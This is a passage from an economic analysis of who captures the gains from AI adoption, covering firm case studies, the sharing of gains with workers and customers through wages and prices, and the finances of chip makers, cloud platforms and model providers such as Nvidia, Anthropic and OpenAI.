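Most of that productivity gain also came before the division used much AI. The chief executive, Dave Bozeman, said the international division was in the first of nine innings in its progress with AI. C.H. Robinson introduced AI agents for global freight only in October 2026, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026). Yet 金融界 attributes the company's 60% productivity gain since 2022 to AI.

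C.H. Robinson's results were stronger in 2026. Its adjusted operating income rose by 20% in the second quarter, even though US freight shipments were still falling, according to a company statement reproduced in Ohlemeier's *C.H. Robinson Extends Multi-Year Outperformance in Q2 2026* (2026). But its operating margin was 5.2%, the same as a year earlier, according to StockStory's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide (NASDAQ:CHRW) Delivers Impressive Q2 CY2026* (2026). Revenue had risen by 19.3%, partly because truck rates went up, which raises a broker's revenue without adding much to its work.

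dpa-AFX's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Inc. Reveals Advance In Q3 Income* (2026) reports a third-quarter net profit of $198.5 million, up 22% on the year before. Prices may again have helped. The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson reports air freight profit growth* (2026) reports that gross profit per tonne of air freight rose by 28.5%, and that figure depends heavily on the gap between what customers pay and what airlines charge. Overall, C.H. Robinson seems to handle more freight with fewer people and to keep some of the benefit. AI is probably part of the reason, but the company's accounts don't show how large a part.

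**WM**, the largest US waste company, says its "smart truck" platform now adds more than $300 million a year to profit, measured as EBITDA. That is roughly 1.2 percentage points of margin on 2025 revenue of about $25 billion. The $300 million is the programme's total annual benefit after several years, not a new gain added each year. EBITDA excludes depreciation of the cameras and computers on the trucks.

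The article attributes the gain to service upgrades, better routes and lower operating costs. Better routes save fuel and driver time, while service upgrades bring in more money from existing customers. The cameras record overfilled bins, which lets WM charge those customers extra or sell them a larger container. This part of the $300 million is still profit, and AI may well have made it possible, but it doesn't come from collecting more rubbish per hour. WM's overall margin also depends on its regular price rises, the price of recycled materials and its 2024 purchase of Stericycle, a medical waste company.

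**Klarna**, a Swedish payments company, partly reversed its shift to AI customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one, but kept the assistant for routine questions.

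Klarna's accounts, published for its US share listing, show a net loss of $244 million in 2023 and a net profit of $21 million in 2024. Even if Klarna gained the full $40 million, that would explain only about 15% of the improvement. Revenue grew by nearly a quarter, and a lender's profit also depends on credit losses and the cost of borrowing. Klarna's workforce shrank sharply between 2022 and 2024, but the company laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The original estimate also appears to include the value of the agents' time but not the later cost of customers leaving or complaining because of worse service.

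**Willis Towers Watson (WTW)**, an insurance broker, expects to save $400 million, mostly by automating processes. With revenue of roughly $10 billion, it would gain about four percentage points of margin if it kept all the savings. That is much larger than WM's figure, but it is a target and doesn't subtract the cost of the programme. "Process automation" can also include ordinary software that follows fixed rules.

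### Cutting costs and raising revenue

Klarna used AI mainly to cut costs, while WM also used it to bring in revenue. Most studies find larger gains from uses that raise revenue. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, for example, firms that wanted better products gained more than firms that wanted to save labour. The finance researchers Acharya, Shao and Xu interpret AI mainly as an aid to innovation, because they found that companies adopting it spend more on research and development and become more productive, with no significant change in operating costs.

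This may partly be because revenue per employee favours uses that raise sales. The studies also compare firms that chose their own strategies, and struggling firms are more likely to choose cost-cutting.

Still, cost-cutting is likely to add less to profit than extra sales, because a firm cannot save more than it spends. If customer service takes 3% of revenue, eliminating it would add only three percentage points to the profit margin. Extra sales have no such limit, but the firm may have to take them from competitors. C.H. Robinson's trucking volume grew by 3% in a quarter when the main US freight index fell by 7.2%, so other firms must have lost business.

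A manager deciding whether to keep using AI can verify a cost saving more easily than a sales gain. The firm can check whether it ended a contract or left a post unfilled, but a rise in sales could be due to AI, a better economy or a rival's mistake.

### Large firms and small ones

Large firms adopt AI more often. In the UK data that Coyle and colleagues use, adoption ranges from 24% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 44% of those with at least 250. Ramp's data show a similar pattern in the United States, but the small firms that do adopt spend more per employee.

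The cost of reorganising helps explain the difference in adoption. Suppose connecting AI to a company's records costs $500,000 regardless of the company's size. That is $50 per employee in a company of 10,000 people and $10,000 per employee in a company of 50. Baslandze and colleagues found that small firms mostly buy subscriptions, while large firms also build tools for their own needs. If productivity gains come from organisation capital, large firms should have an advantage. Consistent with this, Aldasoro and colleagues found bigger gains at medium and large firms in their European study.

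Small firms have the advantage of changing faster. An owner with eight employees can redesign everyone's job in an afternoon, whereas a bank may need months to agree on who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes. A flat structure may help larger firms too. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) tracks AI staff moving between US public companies and finds larger productivity gains from these moves at flat, lean firms.

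A supplier can also do much of the reorganising for small firms. Barwick and colleagues studied a Chinese e-commerce platform where the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains from the built-in AI tools. Most of the growth came from a 47% rise in the number of orders, and the benefits were greatest for sellers whose costs had been highest relative to sales. The small sellers did not have to build a data system or hire a specialist, because the platform had done that work once for all of them, but their competitors could use the same tools.

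## How much passes to workers, customers and rivals?

A firm that gains a lot from AI may have to share the gain. So far, workers seem to have received little of it as pay, although some may have kept part of the saved time. Customers are winning lower prices from Indian IT companies, whereas the largest US law firms raised their rates by about 9% in 2025. Rivals can copy many uses of AI quickly, but there is little evidence on how long early adopters stay ahead.

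### What workers get

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. Workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008), so Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job.

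That conclusion is stronger than the survey supports. Both figures are workers' own estimates, and errors in such estimates push the correlation between them toward zero. In addition, a worker who immediately fills the freed time with more of the same work may report higher output but no time saved.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting and software development. Among chatbot users, 85% said they used the time they saved for other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

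Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official pay records. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. In the two years after its release, using chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the confidence intervals rule out an average effect above 2%. Even users who said they saved more than an hour a day had no detectable gain in pay. When asked directly, 97.7% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

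An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated that workers saved an average of 2.8% of their hours and that 3–7% of the gain reached their pay. A worker who earns $60,000 would save time worth $1,680 a year and receive between $50 and $118 of it. The pay records alone can't establish that the share is this small, because a 2% pay rise would be most of a 2.8% gain. The survey answers and the results for heavy users make a small share more convincing.

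Employers did not necessarily keep the other 93–97% as profit. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots had no detectable change in total hours or wage bills, so they did not save on labour. Any financial gain would have to come from more or better work, but Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check for one.

In the United States, AI may be weakening workers' bargaining position. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares occupations in knowledge-intensive industries by how many of their tasks language models can do or speed up. By 2025, real pay in highly exposed occupations had fallen 4.9% relative to pay in occupations with little exposure, with no detectable difference in employment. By 2026, the relative fall was about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, with no significant change in senior ones.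 Workers in exposed occupations also moved to new employers less often, and low pay became less likely to make them leave, which gives employers more power to set wages.

An employer could therefore profit from AI while barely using it. At the illustrative firm, AI could help with work that accounts for 12 of the 40 spent on payroll. If pay for that work were 4.9% lower, the firm would save about 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 it gained by using AI. But its rivals hire from the same labour market, so the firm could have to pass that saving on to customers too in order to compete.

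Makridis and Johnston compared US industries instead of occupations, using records that cover over 95% of employers. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to AI was associated with 10% higher output by 2024 and a 4.8% higher wage bill. Wages are about 60% of output, so workers received roughly 29 cents of each extra dollar. Firms also have to pay interest and replace worn-out equipment from the other 71 cents, so not all of it is profit. The gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT. Makridis and Johnston credit early tools such as the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, but the pandemic's boost to digital work seems a more likely cause of much of the increase.

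They also found that hourly pay rose by about 1% with exposure, which seems to contradict Azar and colleagues. Both findings could be right if exposed industries grew and raised pay generally, while their most exposed occupations fell behind.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%, and also found that workers at firms that adopted AI earned higher wages. Those workers may have received part of the gain, but the adopters may also have hired more skilled staff. However, *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) found that firms expected financial benefits from automation but did not expect to share them proportionally with workers.

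### Customers who ask for a discount

A freelancer is both a worker and a supplier, so lower prices reduce their pay directly. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, studied Bangladeshi freelancers who find clients through online platforms. Of the 21 participants who used generative AI in their own work, 13 also said it was replacing freelance work. They said quicker work had brought lower prices, and some clients used AI as a reason to cut their offers. Each freelancer has a reason to use AI, but when competitors and clients use it too, the market price falls. The study is small, but its findings match what the Cournot example predicts when many sellers share a saving.

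Large companies also argue that their suppliers should pass on savings from AI. KPMG International, the umbrella body of the accounting network, told its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, to do so and threatened to replace it, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). The fee fell 14%, from $416,000 in 2024 to $357,000 in 2025. If the audit had cost Grant Thornton 80% of the old fee, the firm would have needed to cut that cost by almost 18% to earn the same dollar profit.

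AI may explain only part of that discount. KPMG also argued that its books were fairly simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them. A survey published in November 2025 found that average audit fees were still rising in every European country it covered except one. KPMG, which sells audits itself, told reporters that developing and running AI can add costs.

Price pressure is more widespread in Indian IT services, where companies such as TCS, Infosys and HCLTech build and maintain software for clients abroad. Clients are demanding steep price cuts and have taken some work in-house, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts*. Wright Research, an Indian investment firm, has collected statements from the companies' chief executives:

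- **TCS** typically passes 10–15% of the productivity saving to the client at signing, and usually recovers the money by taking on extra work in the same negotiation. The client's bill may therefore stay the same while it gets more for its money, which hides the price cut in TCS's revenue.
- **HCLTech** needs 25–30% more effort to earn the same revenue as before. If "effort" means the amount of work delivered, each unit of work now earns 20–23% less. Output per engineer would have to rise by 25–30% just to make up for that.
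- **Infosys** tracks how much AI lowers its revenue but does not publish the figure.

The Tribune reports that the brokerage Kotak assumes AI will reduce prices in Indian IT services by 3.5%, starting when large multi-year contracts come up for renewal. If this is a yearly average across all contracts, and a fifth are renewed each year, the renewed contracts would be about 17.5% cheaper. The rating agency ICRA, in *IT Services* (2026), expects the companies' dollar revenue to grow by 3–4% in the year to March 2027. If both forecasts are right, the companies will do about 7% more work for that increase in revenue. Margins may not show the pressure yet because, according to New Kerala's *Indian IT Services Growth Stays Range-Bound at 3% Amid AI Deflation Pressures*, the falling rupee is hiding it. These companies earn much of their revenue in foreign currency but pay many of their staff in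 rupees.

Prices have gone up at the top of the US legal market. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that revenue at the 100 highest-earning law firms grew by 13% in 2025, while billable hours at 50 of those firms rose by only 0.1%. Meanwhile, clients moved some routine work from firms charging more than $1,000 an hour to firms charging about $600.

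Zhang and colleagues explain how better AI at cheap firms could raise prices at expensive ones. In the simplest version of their model, a firm's most profitable markup over cost is 1 divided by the average price sensitivity of its work, which is the share of work it loses for each extra dollar on the hourly rate. Suppose that share is 0.2% for work where clients want a firm they trust and 0.5% for routine work. If a firm has equal amounts of both, the average is 0.35% and the best markup is about $286 an hour. If cheaper firms take so much of the routine work that it makes up only a fifth of what remains, the average falls to 0.26% and the best markup rises to about $385. The firm still earns less overall, because it has lost more than a third of its work.

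The legal data fit this model but do not show that AI caused the higher rates. Clients were already moving work to cheaper firms before generative AI. The average rate can also rise without any price increase, because the cheaper work has left.

### How contracts divide a time saving

Suppose an advertising agency needs 100 hours for a campaign. Its staff cost $100 an hour, and it charges the client $150 an hour. AI cuts the work to 70 hours and costs $500. The agency reduces its staff costs in line with hours, so it saves $2,500 after paying for the AI. Under contracts that pay by result, the client pays $20,000 if the campaign meets its sales target and nothing otherwise.

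| Contract | Client pays | Agency's costs | Agency's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Hourly, same rate | $10,500 | $7,500 | $3,000 |
| Fixed fee, until renewal | $15,000 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Fixed fee, cut by 20% at renewal | $12,000 | $7,500 | $4,500 |
| By result, 75% chance of success | $15,000 on average | $7,500 | $7,500 on average |
| By result, 65% chance of success | $13,000 on average | $7,500 | $5,500 on average |

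Under hourly billing, the client saves $4,500, which is more than the whole net saving, so the agency is worse off for using AI. It would have to raise its rate to about $179 to earn its original $5,000. If it can't reduce its staff costs or find other work for the freed hours, its profit at the original rate is zero. To maintain its profit, an hourly seller has to charge more per hour or find more work.

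A fixed fee lets the agency keep the saving until the client renegotiates. According to TBR's *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?*, the consulting firm Accenture still bills largely for time and materials but is moving toward fixed prices. Keeping such savings may be one attraction of the change. TBR also reports that cost-conscious clients have begun to demand lower prices because of AI.

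When the client pays by result, the agency keeps the time saving but bears the risk of failure. A ten-percentage-point drop in the chance of success costs it $2,000, most of what AI saved. None of these contracts protects the agency for long if a competitor with the same tools offers the same result for less.

### Have prices fallen across whole industries?

In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the quarter of US industries that used AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive group grew about two percentage points a year more slowly, after allowing for the earlier difference between the two groups. Labour's share of costs also fell. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused either change.

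AI is unlikely to explain most of the price gap. ChatGPT didn't come out until November 2022, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported productivity gains of only about 0.1% a year. Energy and goods prices also jumped in 2022, which probably most affected the industries that use the least AI.

Swedroe, who writes about investment research, summarises a study of 24 EU countries using 2024 data on AI adoption. Producer price inflation was 0.3–0.6 percentage points lower where the share of firms using AI was ten points higher, and the link was strongest in services. If only the additional adopters slowed their price increases, their prices would have to rise by 3–6 points less each year. That is more than they would need to pass on a one-time 4% productivity gain in full, so either their rivals also held prices down or something other than AI was involved.

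New firms could be part of the reason. A paper by José Carreño of Oregon State University found that industries more exposed to AI had more new businesses and lower producer prices, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition*. In the earlier example of four competitors, a fifth firm removed the gain in the same way.

### How quickly rivals catch up

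Yu and colleagues found that AI adoption among S&P 500 companies had more than quadrupled from 5% in 2022, although it grew more slowly outside the technology sector. A company's rivals can get the same chatbot or drafting tool just by subscribing, and so can its customers, as Indian IT companies have found.

Teece's argument suggests that an advantage lasts longer if the adopter also has something scarce, such as an insurer's private claims records. A new auditor needs a licence and has to persuade clients to change firms. In law, trust and long relationships still seem to matter. The share of US lawyers in private employment who worked outside law firms barely rose, from 28.7% in 2019 to 29.0% in 2024, so companies have not rushed to replace outside lawyers with their own staff.

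Some of this protection may be temporary. Zhang and colleagues report that the best AI system completed about 7% of the tasks in a demanding legal test in May 2026 and 25% by October. Lower-priced firms also seem keener to use AI. Among 41 large law firms, the group that junior lawyers ranked highest for AI integration in a survey averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million for the lowest-ranked group.

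Scale could help large firms stay ahead. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) used job advertisements to identify US firms that set prices with AI. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to do so, and the firms that did then grew faster and became more profitable. The study can't fully separate the effect of the software from these firms' other strengths. If the software raised profits by finding customers who would pay more, those customers were left worse off instead of sharing in a saving.

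AI investment may also make industries more concentrated. The 2023 study by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that growth linked to AI investment came mostly from firms that were already large, and that industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. The study covered the years before language models were common, when firms had to hire specialists to build AI. Small firms can now rent a model instead, which is much easier, so the effect may be weaker.

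There is still no good measure of how long adopters' profits last. A study of US factories found that those that used AI early grew faster over the following four years, but it had no later profit figures. Evidence on markups is indirect. A falling labour share could mean that firms charge more relative to their costs, but it could also mean that they use more equipment.

### Where customers get the most

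Freelance writing and image work is probably closest to full pass-through, because there are many sellers and clients can easily switch between them or, often, do the work themselves with the same tools. Indian IT services come next. Their clients are large, can choose among several similar suppliers and regularly renegotiate. The companies can soften the effect by selling more work, but pass-through should rise as old contracts expire.

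Lower audit fees look further away. KPMG could bargain well because it knows exactly how auditors use AI. Most companies lack that knowledge, and changing auditors is disruptive. Fees could still fall if more clients credibly threaten to leave.

Premium legal work shows the least sign of gains being passed on to clients, since a client in a billion-dollar dispute has little reason to risk losing the case to save a few hundred dollars an hour. In routine legal work, a client can save about 40% by moving from a firm that charges $1,000 an hour to one that charges $600, even if neither firm cuts its rates.

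## Who earns money along the AI supply chain today?

AI suppliers also take a share of an adopter's gain, and so far chip makers have earned most of the suppliers' profit. In its latest quarter, Nvidia kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating profit. Anthropic came close to breaking even, and OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar it took in. But adopters' bills probably cover only a small part of what Nvidia earns, because much of its revenue comes from companies building data centres for customers they expect to have later.

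| Company | Quarter | Revenue | Operating result | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | August to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −109% (adjusted) |

Nvidia published its results on 17 November. Anthropic's results come from the filing for its public share sale that month. OpenAI is still private, and its loss figure comes from documents seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

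### Following one dollar

Suppose an adopter pays $1 to a software company whose product uses Anthropic's model, and the software company spends 30 cents of it on the model. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on computing. At that rate, about 17 of the 30 cents go to a cloud platform. If the platform spends half of that on chips, the chip maker receives about 9 cents, of which about 6 cents is operating profit at Nvidia's margin.

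| | Adopter buys from a software company | Adopter buys from Anthropic directly |
|---|---|---|
| Software company receives | $1.00 | – |
| Model provider receives | $0.30 | $1.00 |
| Cloud platform receives | $0.17 | $0.58 |
| Chip maker receives | $0.09 | $0.29 |
| Chip maker's operating profit | $0.06 | $0.19 |

The 30-cent and one-half figures are assumptions, and the platform would keep more of the money if it used chips it designed itself. Still, the example suggests that only a modest part of an adopter's dollar becomes profit for chip makers.

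Nvidia's profit is so large because its customers buy far more chips than today's AI sales could pay for. It sold $107.6 billion of data centre products in the quarter, four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies also sell AI, and cloud platforms use chips in their own products, but much of this spending is for computing that customers will use over several years. Nvidia also paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and share buybacks during the quarter, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue.

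### Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8%, so making the chips cost about a quarter of its revenue. Operating expenses, including the design of new chips, took only another 8%. Over the year, revenue doubled while operating expenses rose by 57%. Nvidia owns the kind of scarce, specialised asset whose owner Teece thought would capture the profit from an innovation.

The largest cloud and internet companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the next quarter. On expected revenue of $130 billion, a fall of three percentage points would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion. Higher memory chip prices may be one reason for the lower margin, in which case some of Nvidia's profit is moving to its suppliers.

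Nvidia's commitments to buy from those suppliers also rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and are now more than three times its quarterly revenue. If cloud platforms cut their orders, Nvidia might have to pay for parts it no longer needs.

### Cloud platforms

Cloud platforms' earnings from AI are harder to establish. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet combine AI computing with ordinary storage, databases and web hosting in their cloud results, so a high margin for the whole business would not show that renting out AI chips is profitable. Cape Fear Advisors notes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's two largest reported computing deals, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' filings only as part of a larger total.

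The evidence is better on what platforms receive from model providers. Zitron (2026), who saw OpenAI's audited accounts, reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* that the company's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion that year. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion, so it owed Microsoft $1.32 for each dollar it earned. About $10.6 billion of the expenses to Microsoft was for research and development, probably mostly training, and $6 billion was part of the direct cost of OpenAI's sales. SpaceX now rents out computing as well, and charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month.

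Computing is scarce enough that platforms charge a premium for quick delivery. Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter computing under short-term commitments and says this "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. If the premium was 25%, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion in the quarter, or 6 cents of each dollar of revenue.

Platforms also earn money from selling the models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The filing does not disclose how much Anthropic pays each company. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic, resells its models and owns part of the company, so it could profit in all three ways from a single customer's purchase.

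### Anthropic's first public accounts

Anthropic filed its accounts publicly on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $0.97 billion |
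| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.57 billion |

The computing figures for the first two quarters are estimates based on the half-year total in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) and growth rates from Strauss and O'Reilly.

Anthropic's operating result swings because the company usually orders computing 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that leases aircraft and must pay for them whether or not it fills the seats. In the second quarter, revenue grew by 144% and computing costs by 64%, which produced Anthropic's only operating profit in seven quarters. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47% and computing costs by 77%.

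Anthropic blames its third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of short-term computing and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term computing had cost 11% less. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion, an 8% margin, the same margin it reported for the second quarter.

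Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin, which excludes pay in shares and the donations. It fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. Excluding the donations is reasonable if the charge is unusual, but staff would presumably want more cash if they received no shares, so the 15% probably overstates Anthropic's profitability.

For each dollar of third-quarter revenue, Anthropic had $1.03 in costs: 58 cents for computing, 10 cents for staff, 12 cents for the donation charge and 23 cents for everything else. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic counts the full price of its sales through cloud marketplaces as revenue. The marketplaces' share must therefore be among its costs, and could account for much of the 23 cents.

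Customers are also getting lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is about 3.5% of third-quarter revenue.

### Why Anthropic's net loss is so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, although its operations lost only $1.3 billion. Most of the difference, $94.3 billion, comes from convertible notes and similar contracts. A convertible note is a loan that the company repays in shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and will receive shares currently worth $1 billion. If the company's value triples, the company owes shares worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid nothing.

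A company whose value is rising quickly can therefore report very large losses, though the charges should stop once the notes convert to shares. The investor may record a gain for the same reason, as Amazon did on its stake in Anthropic. Neither the loss nor the gain is much evidence of whether selling AI is profitable.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, despite an operating loss of about $0.7 billion. Paying employees in shares lowers profit without using cash, and interest on Anthropic's large savings also added to its cash flow.

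### Serving a model and training the next one

Anthropic looks very profitable if you exclude training costs. Its direct cost of revenue was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so its gross margin was about 85%. Its operating margin over the same six months was −4%.

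Much of the gap is spending on computing that doesn't serve paying customers, mainly training and research. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in total, and at least $6.5 billion of that, or 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, went to these other uses. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion, but that is more than the total, so it probably includes other research costs.

Anthropic's 85% gross margin mainly shows that its prices are well above the cost of answering requests. It would be a good guide to long-run profit if Anthropic could stop training and keep its customers, but many would switch when a competitor released a better model. Training is therefore closer to a running cost, and the margin that includes it is more useful.

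Counting training costs immediately can also make a growing provider look worse than it is. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $6 billion before its successor replaces it. If the provider spends $8 billion on the successor during that time, its accounts show a loss of $2 billion, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. Whether this is a good business depends on what the successor earns, which isn't known yet.

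Definitions of gross margin also vary. Before the filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) cited investor documents that put Anthropic's gross margin at roughly 50% and projected 77% by 2028. Margins may have improved since, but a jump from roughly 50% to 85% within months suggests the two figures were calculated by deducting different costs.

### OpenAI's larger losses

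OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter of 2026, from $6.7 billion to about $10 billion. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% to −109%, but its loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply that costs grew by about $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show that for each dollar of revenue, it spent 57 cents on direct costs, $1.47 on research and development, 44 cents on sales and marketing, and 12 cents on administration. Its gross margin was about 43%, half of Anthropic's margin in the first half of 2026. Most of OpenAI's loss came from research, but without any research spending it would still have had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion.

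The revenue figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic includes all sales made through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer spends $100 on a model through a cloud platform, the platform keeps $20 and the provider's other costs are $70, the provider earns $10 under either method. Its margin is 10% if it reports the full $100 as revenue, but 12.5% if it reports only the $80 it receives. This accounting difference explains part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI, but not the gap between one company's small loss and the other's $10.9 billion loss.

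### Companies that build on others' models

Software companies that build products on rented models pay for each request, a cost that older software companies mostly avoided. Suppose a company charges $40 per user a month and pays $4 of that for hosting and support, which gives a gross margin of 90%. If it adds AI features and a typical user consumes $8 of tokens a month, the margin falls to 70%. A heavy user who consumes $50 of tokens costs the company $14 a month more than they pay. If one user in ten is that heavy, the average margin is about 60%.

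Software suppliers increasingly charge for use on top of a subscription, partly because this protects their margins. It also moves the risk of a large bill to the adopter.

Falling token prices help these companies at first. The 41% fall that Ramp measured between March and September 2026 would cut the cost of the typical user's tokens to $4.72 and raise the margin on that user from 70% to 78%. But competing software companies would get the same saving, so customers would probably receive much of it.

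The margins of companies that sell AI applications are less certain than Nvidia's or Anthropic's. Many application sellers are private and don't publish accounts, and large software companies often report AI features together with the rest of their products.

### Apollo's comparison of the layers

In a note of 7 August, Apollo (2026) compared profit margins across four layers: energy, chips and equipment, cloud computing, and models and applications. The most profitable layer had an average margin of 41%, while models and applications averaged −59%. Apollo concluded that investors, not customers, were paying for the profits in the layers further up the chain, and that those profits would last only as long as investors kept covering the losses in models and applications.

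The averages are rough. The "models and applications" layer contains only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it includes no company that mainly builds on other companies' models. Apollo used estimates made before Anthropic's filing, and its figure for OpenAI was from the first quarter. The other layers include a lot of business unrelated to AI, such as Samsung's phones and Foxconn's assembly of other companies' electronics.

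Apollo also gave each company equal weight. The simple average of OpenAI's and Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted margins is −47%. Dividing their combined profit by their combined revenue gives a smaller loss, −31%, because Anthropic is now the larger company. Both figures mostly reflect OpenAI's losses.

Apollo's conclusion fits OpenAI much better than Anthropic. OpenAI's costs are about twice its revenue, so investors have to cover the difference. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion from customers in the first nine months of 2026 and spent about $19 billion on computing, so that revenue could cover its computing bill. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion. The largest cloud platforms can also buy chips with profits from online shopping, advertising and office software. That money comes from customers, but mostly not from AI customers.

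### How long does a chip last?

Cloud platforms' profits depend heavily on how long they expect their chips to last, because that determines how much depreciation they deduct each year. Suppose a platform buys chips for $12 billion, rents them out for $5 billion a year, and spends $1.5 billion a year on electricity, buildings and staff.

| Assumed life of the chips | Depreciation per year | Operating profit per year | Operating margin |
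|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4 billion | −$0.5 billion | −10% |
| 4 years | $3 billion | $0.5 billion | 10% |
| 6 years | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | 30% |

The platform has the same chips, customers and cash in every row. If it assumes the chips will stay useful for six years but better ones make them worthless after four, it will have reported $6 billion of profit and will then have to record a $4 billion loss. This risk is greater for AI chips than for buildings because new generations of chips arrive quickly and customers may pay much less for the old ones.

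Depreciation also makes the whole supply chain look more profitable during a building boom. Nvidia would record the $12 billion sale and a gross profit of about $9 billion at once, while the platform would deduct only $2 billion to $4 billion in its first year. If platforms later bought the same amount each year, their depreciation would catch up with their spending and the chain's combined profit would fall, even if nothing had gone wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about the record profits of AI infrastructure companies.

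Anthropic's accounts will become harder to compare with its earlier ones as it leases more equipment itself. Strauss and O'Reilly report that it has $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom. When Anthropic buys computing as a service, it deducts the cost as the capacity becomes available. It treats these leases more like equipment it has bought. Under US rules, a company with this kind of lease records part of each payment as interest, which is not deducted from operating profit. If Anthropic leased $5 billion of chips for $1.2 billion a year over five years, it would deduct $1 billion a year from operating profit and record the other $0.2 billion as interest. Its annual operating profit would be $0.2 billion higher than if it had paid the same amount to a cloud platform.

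### Suppliers that finance their customers

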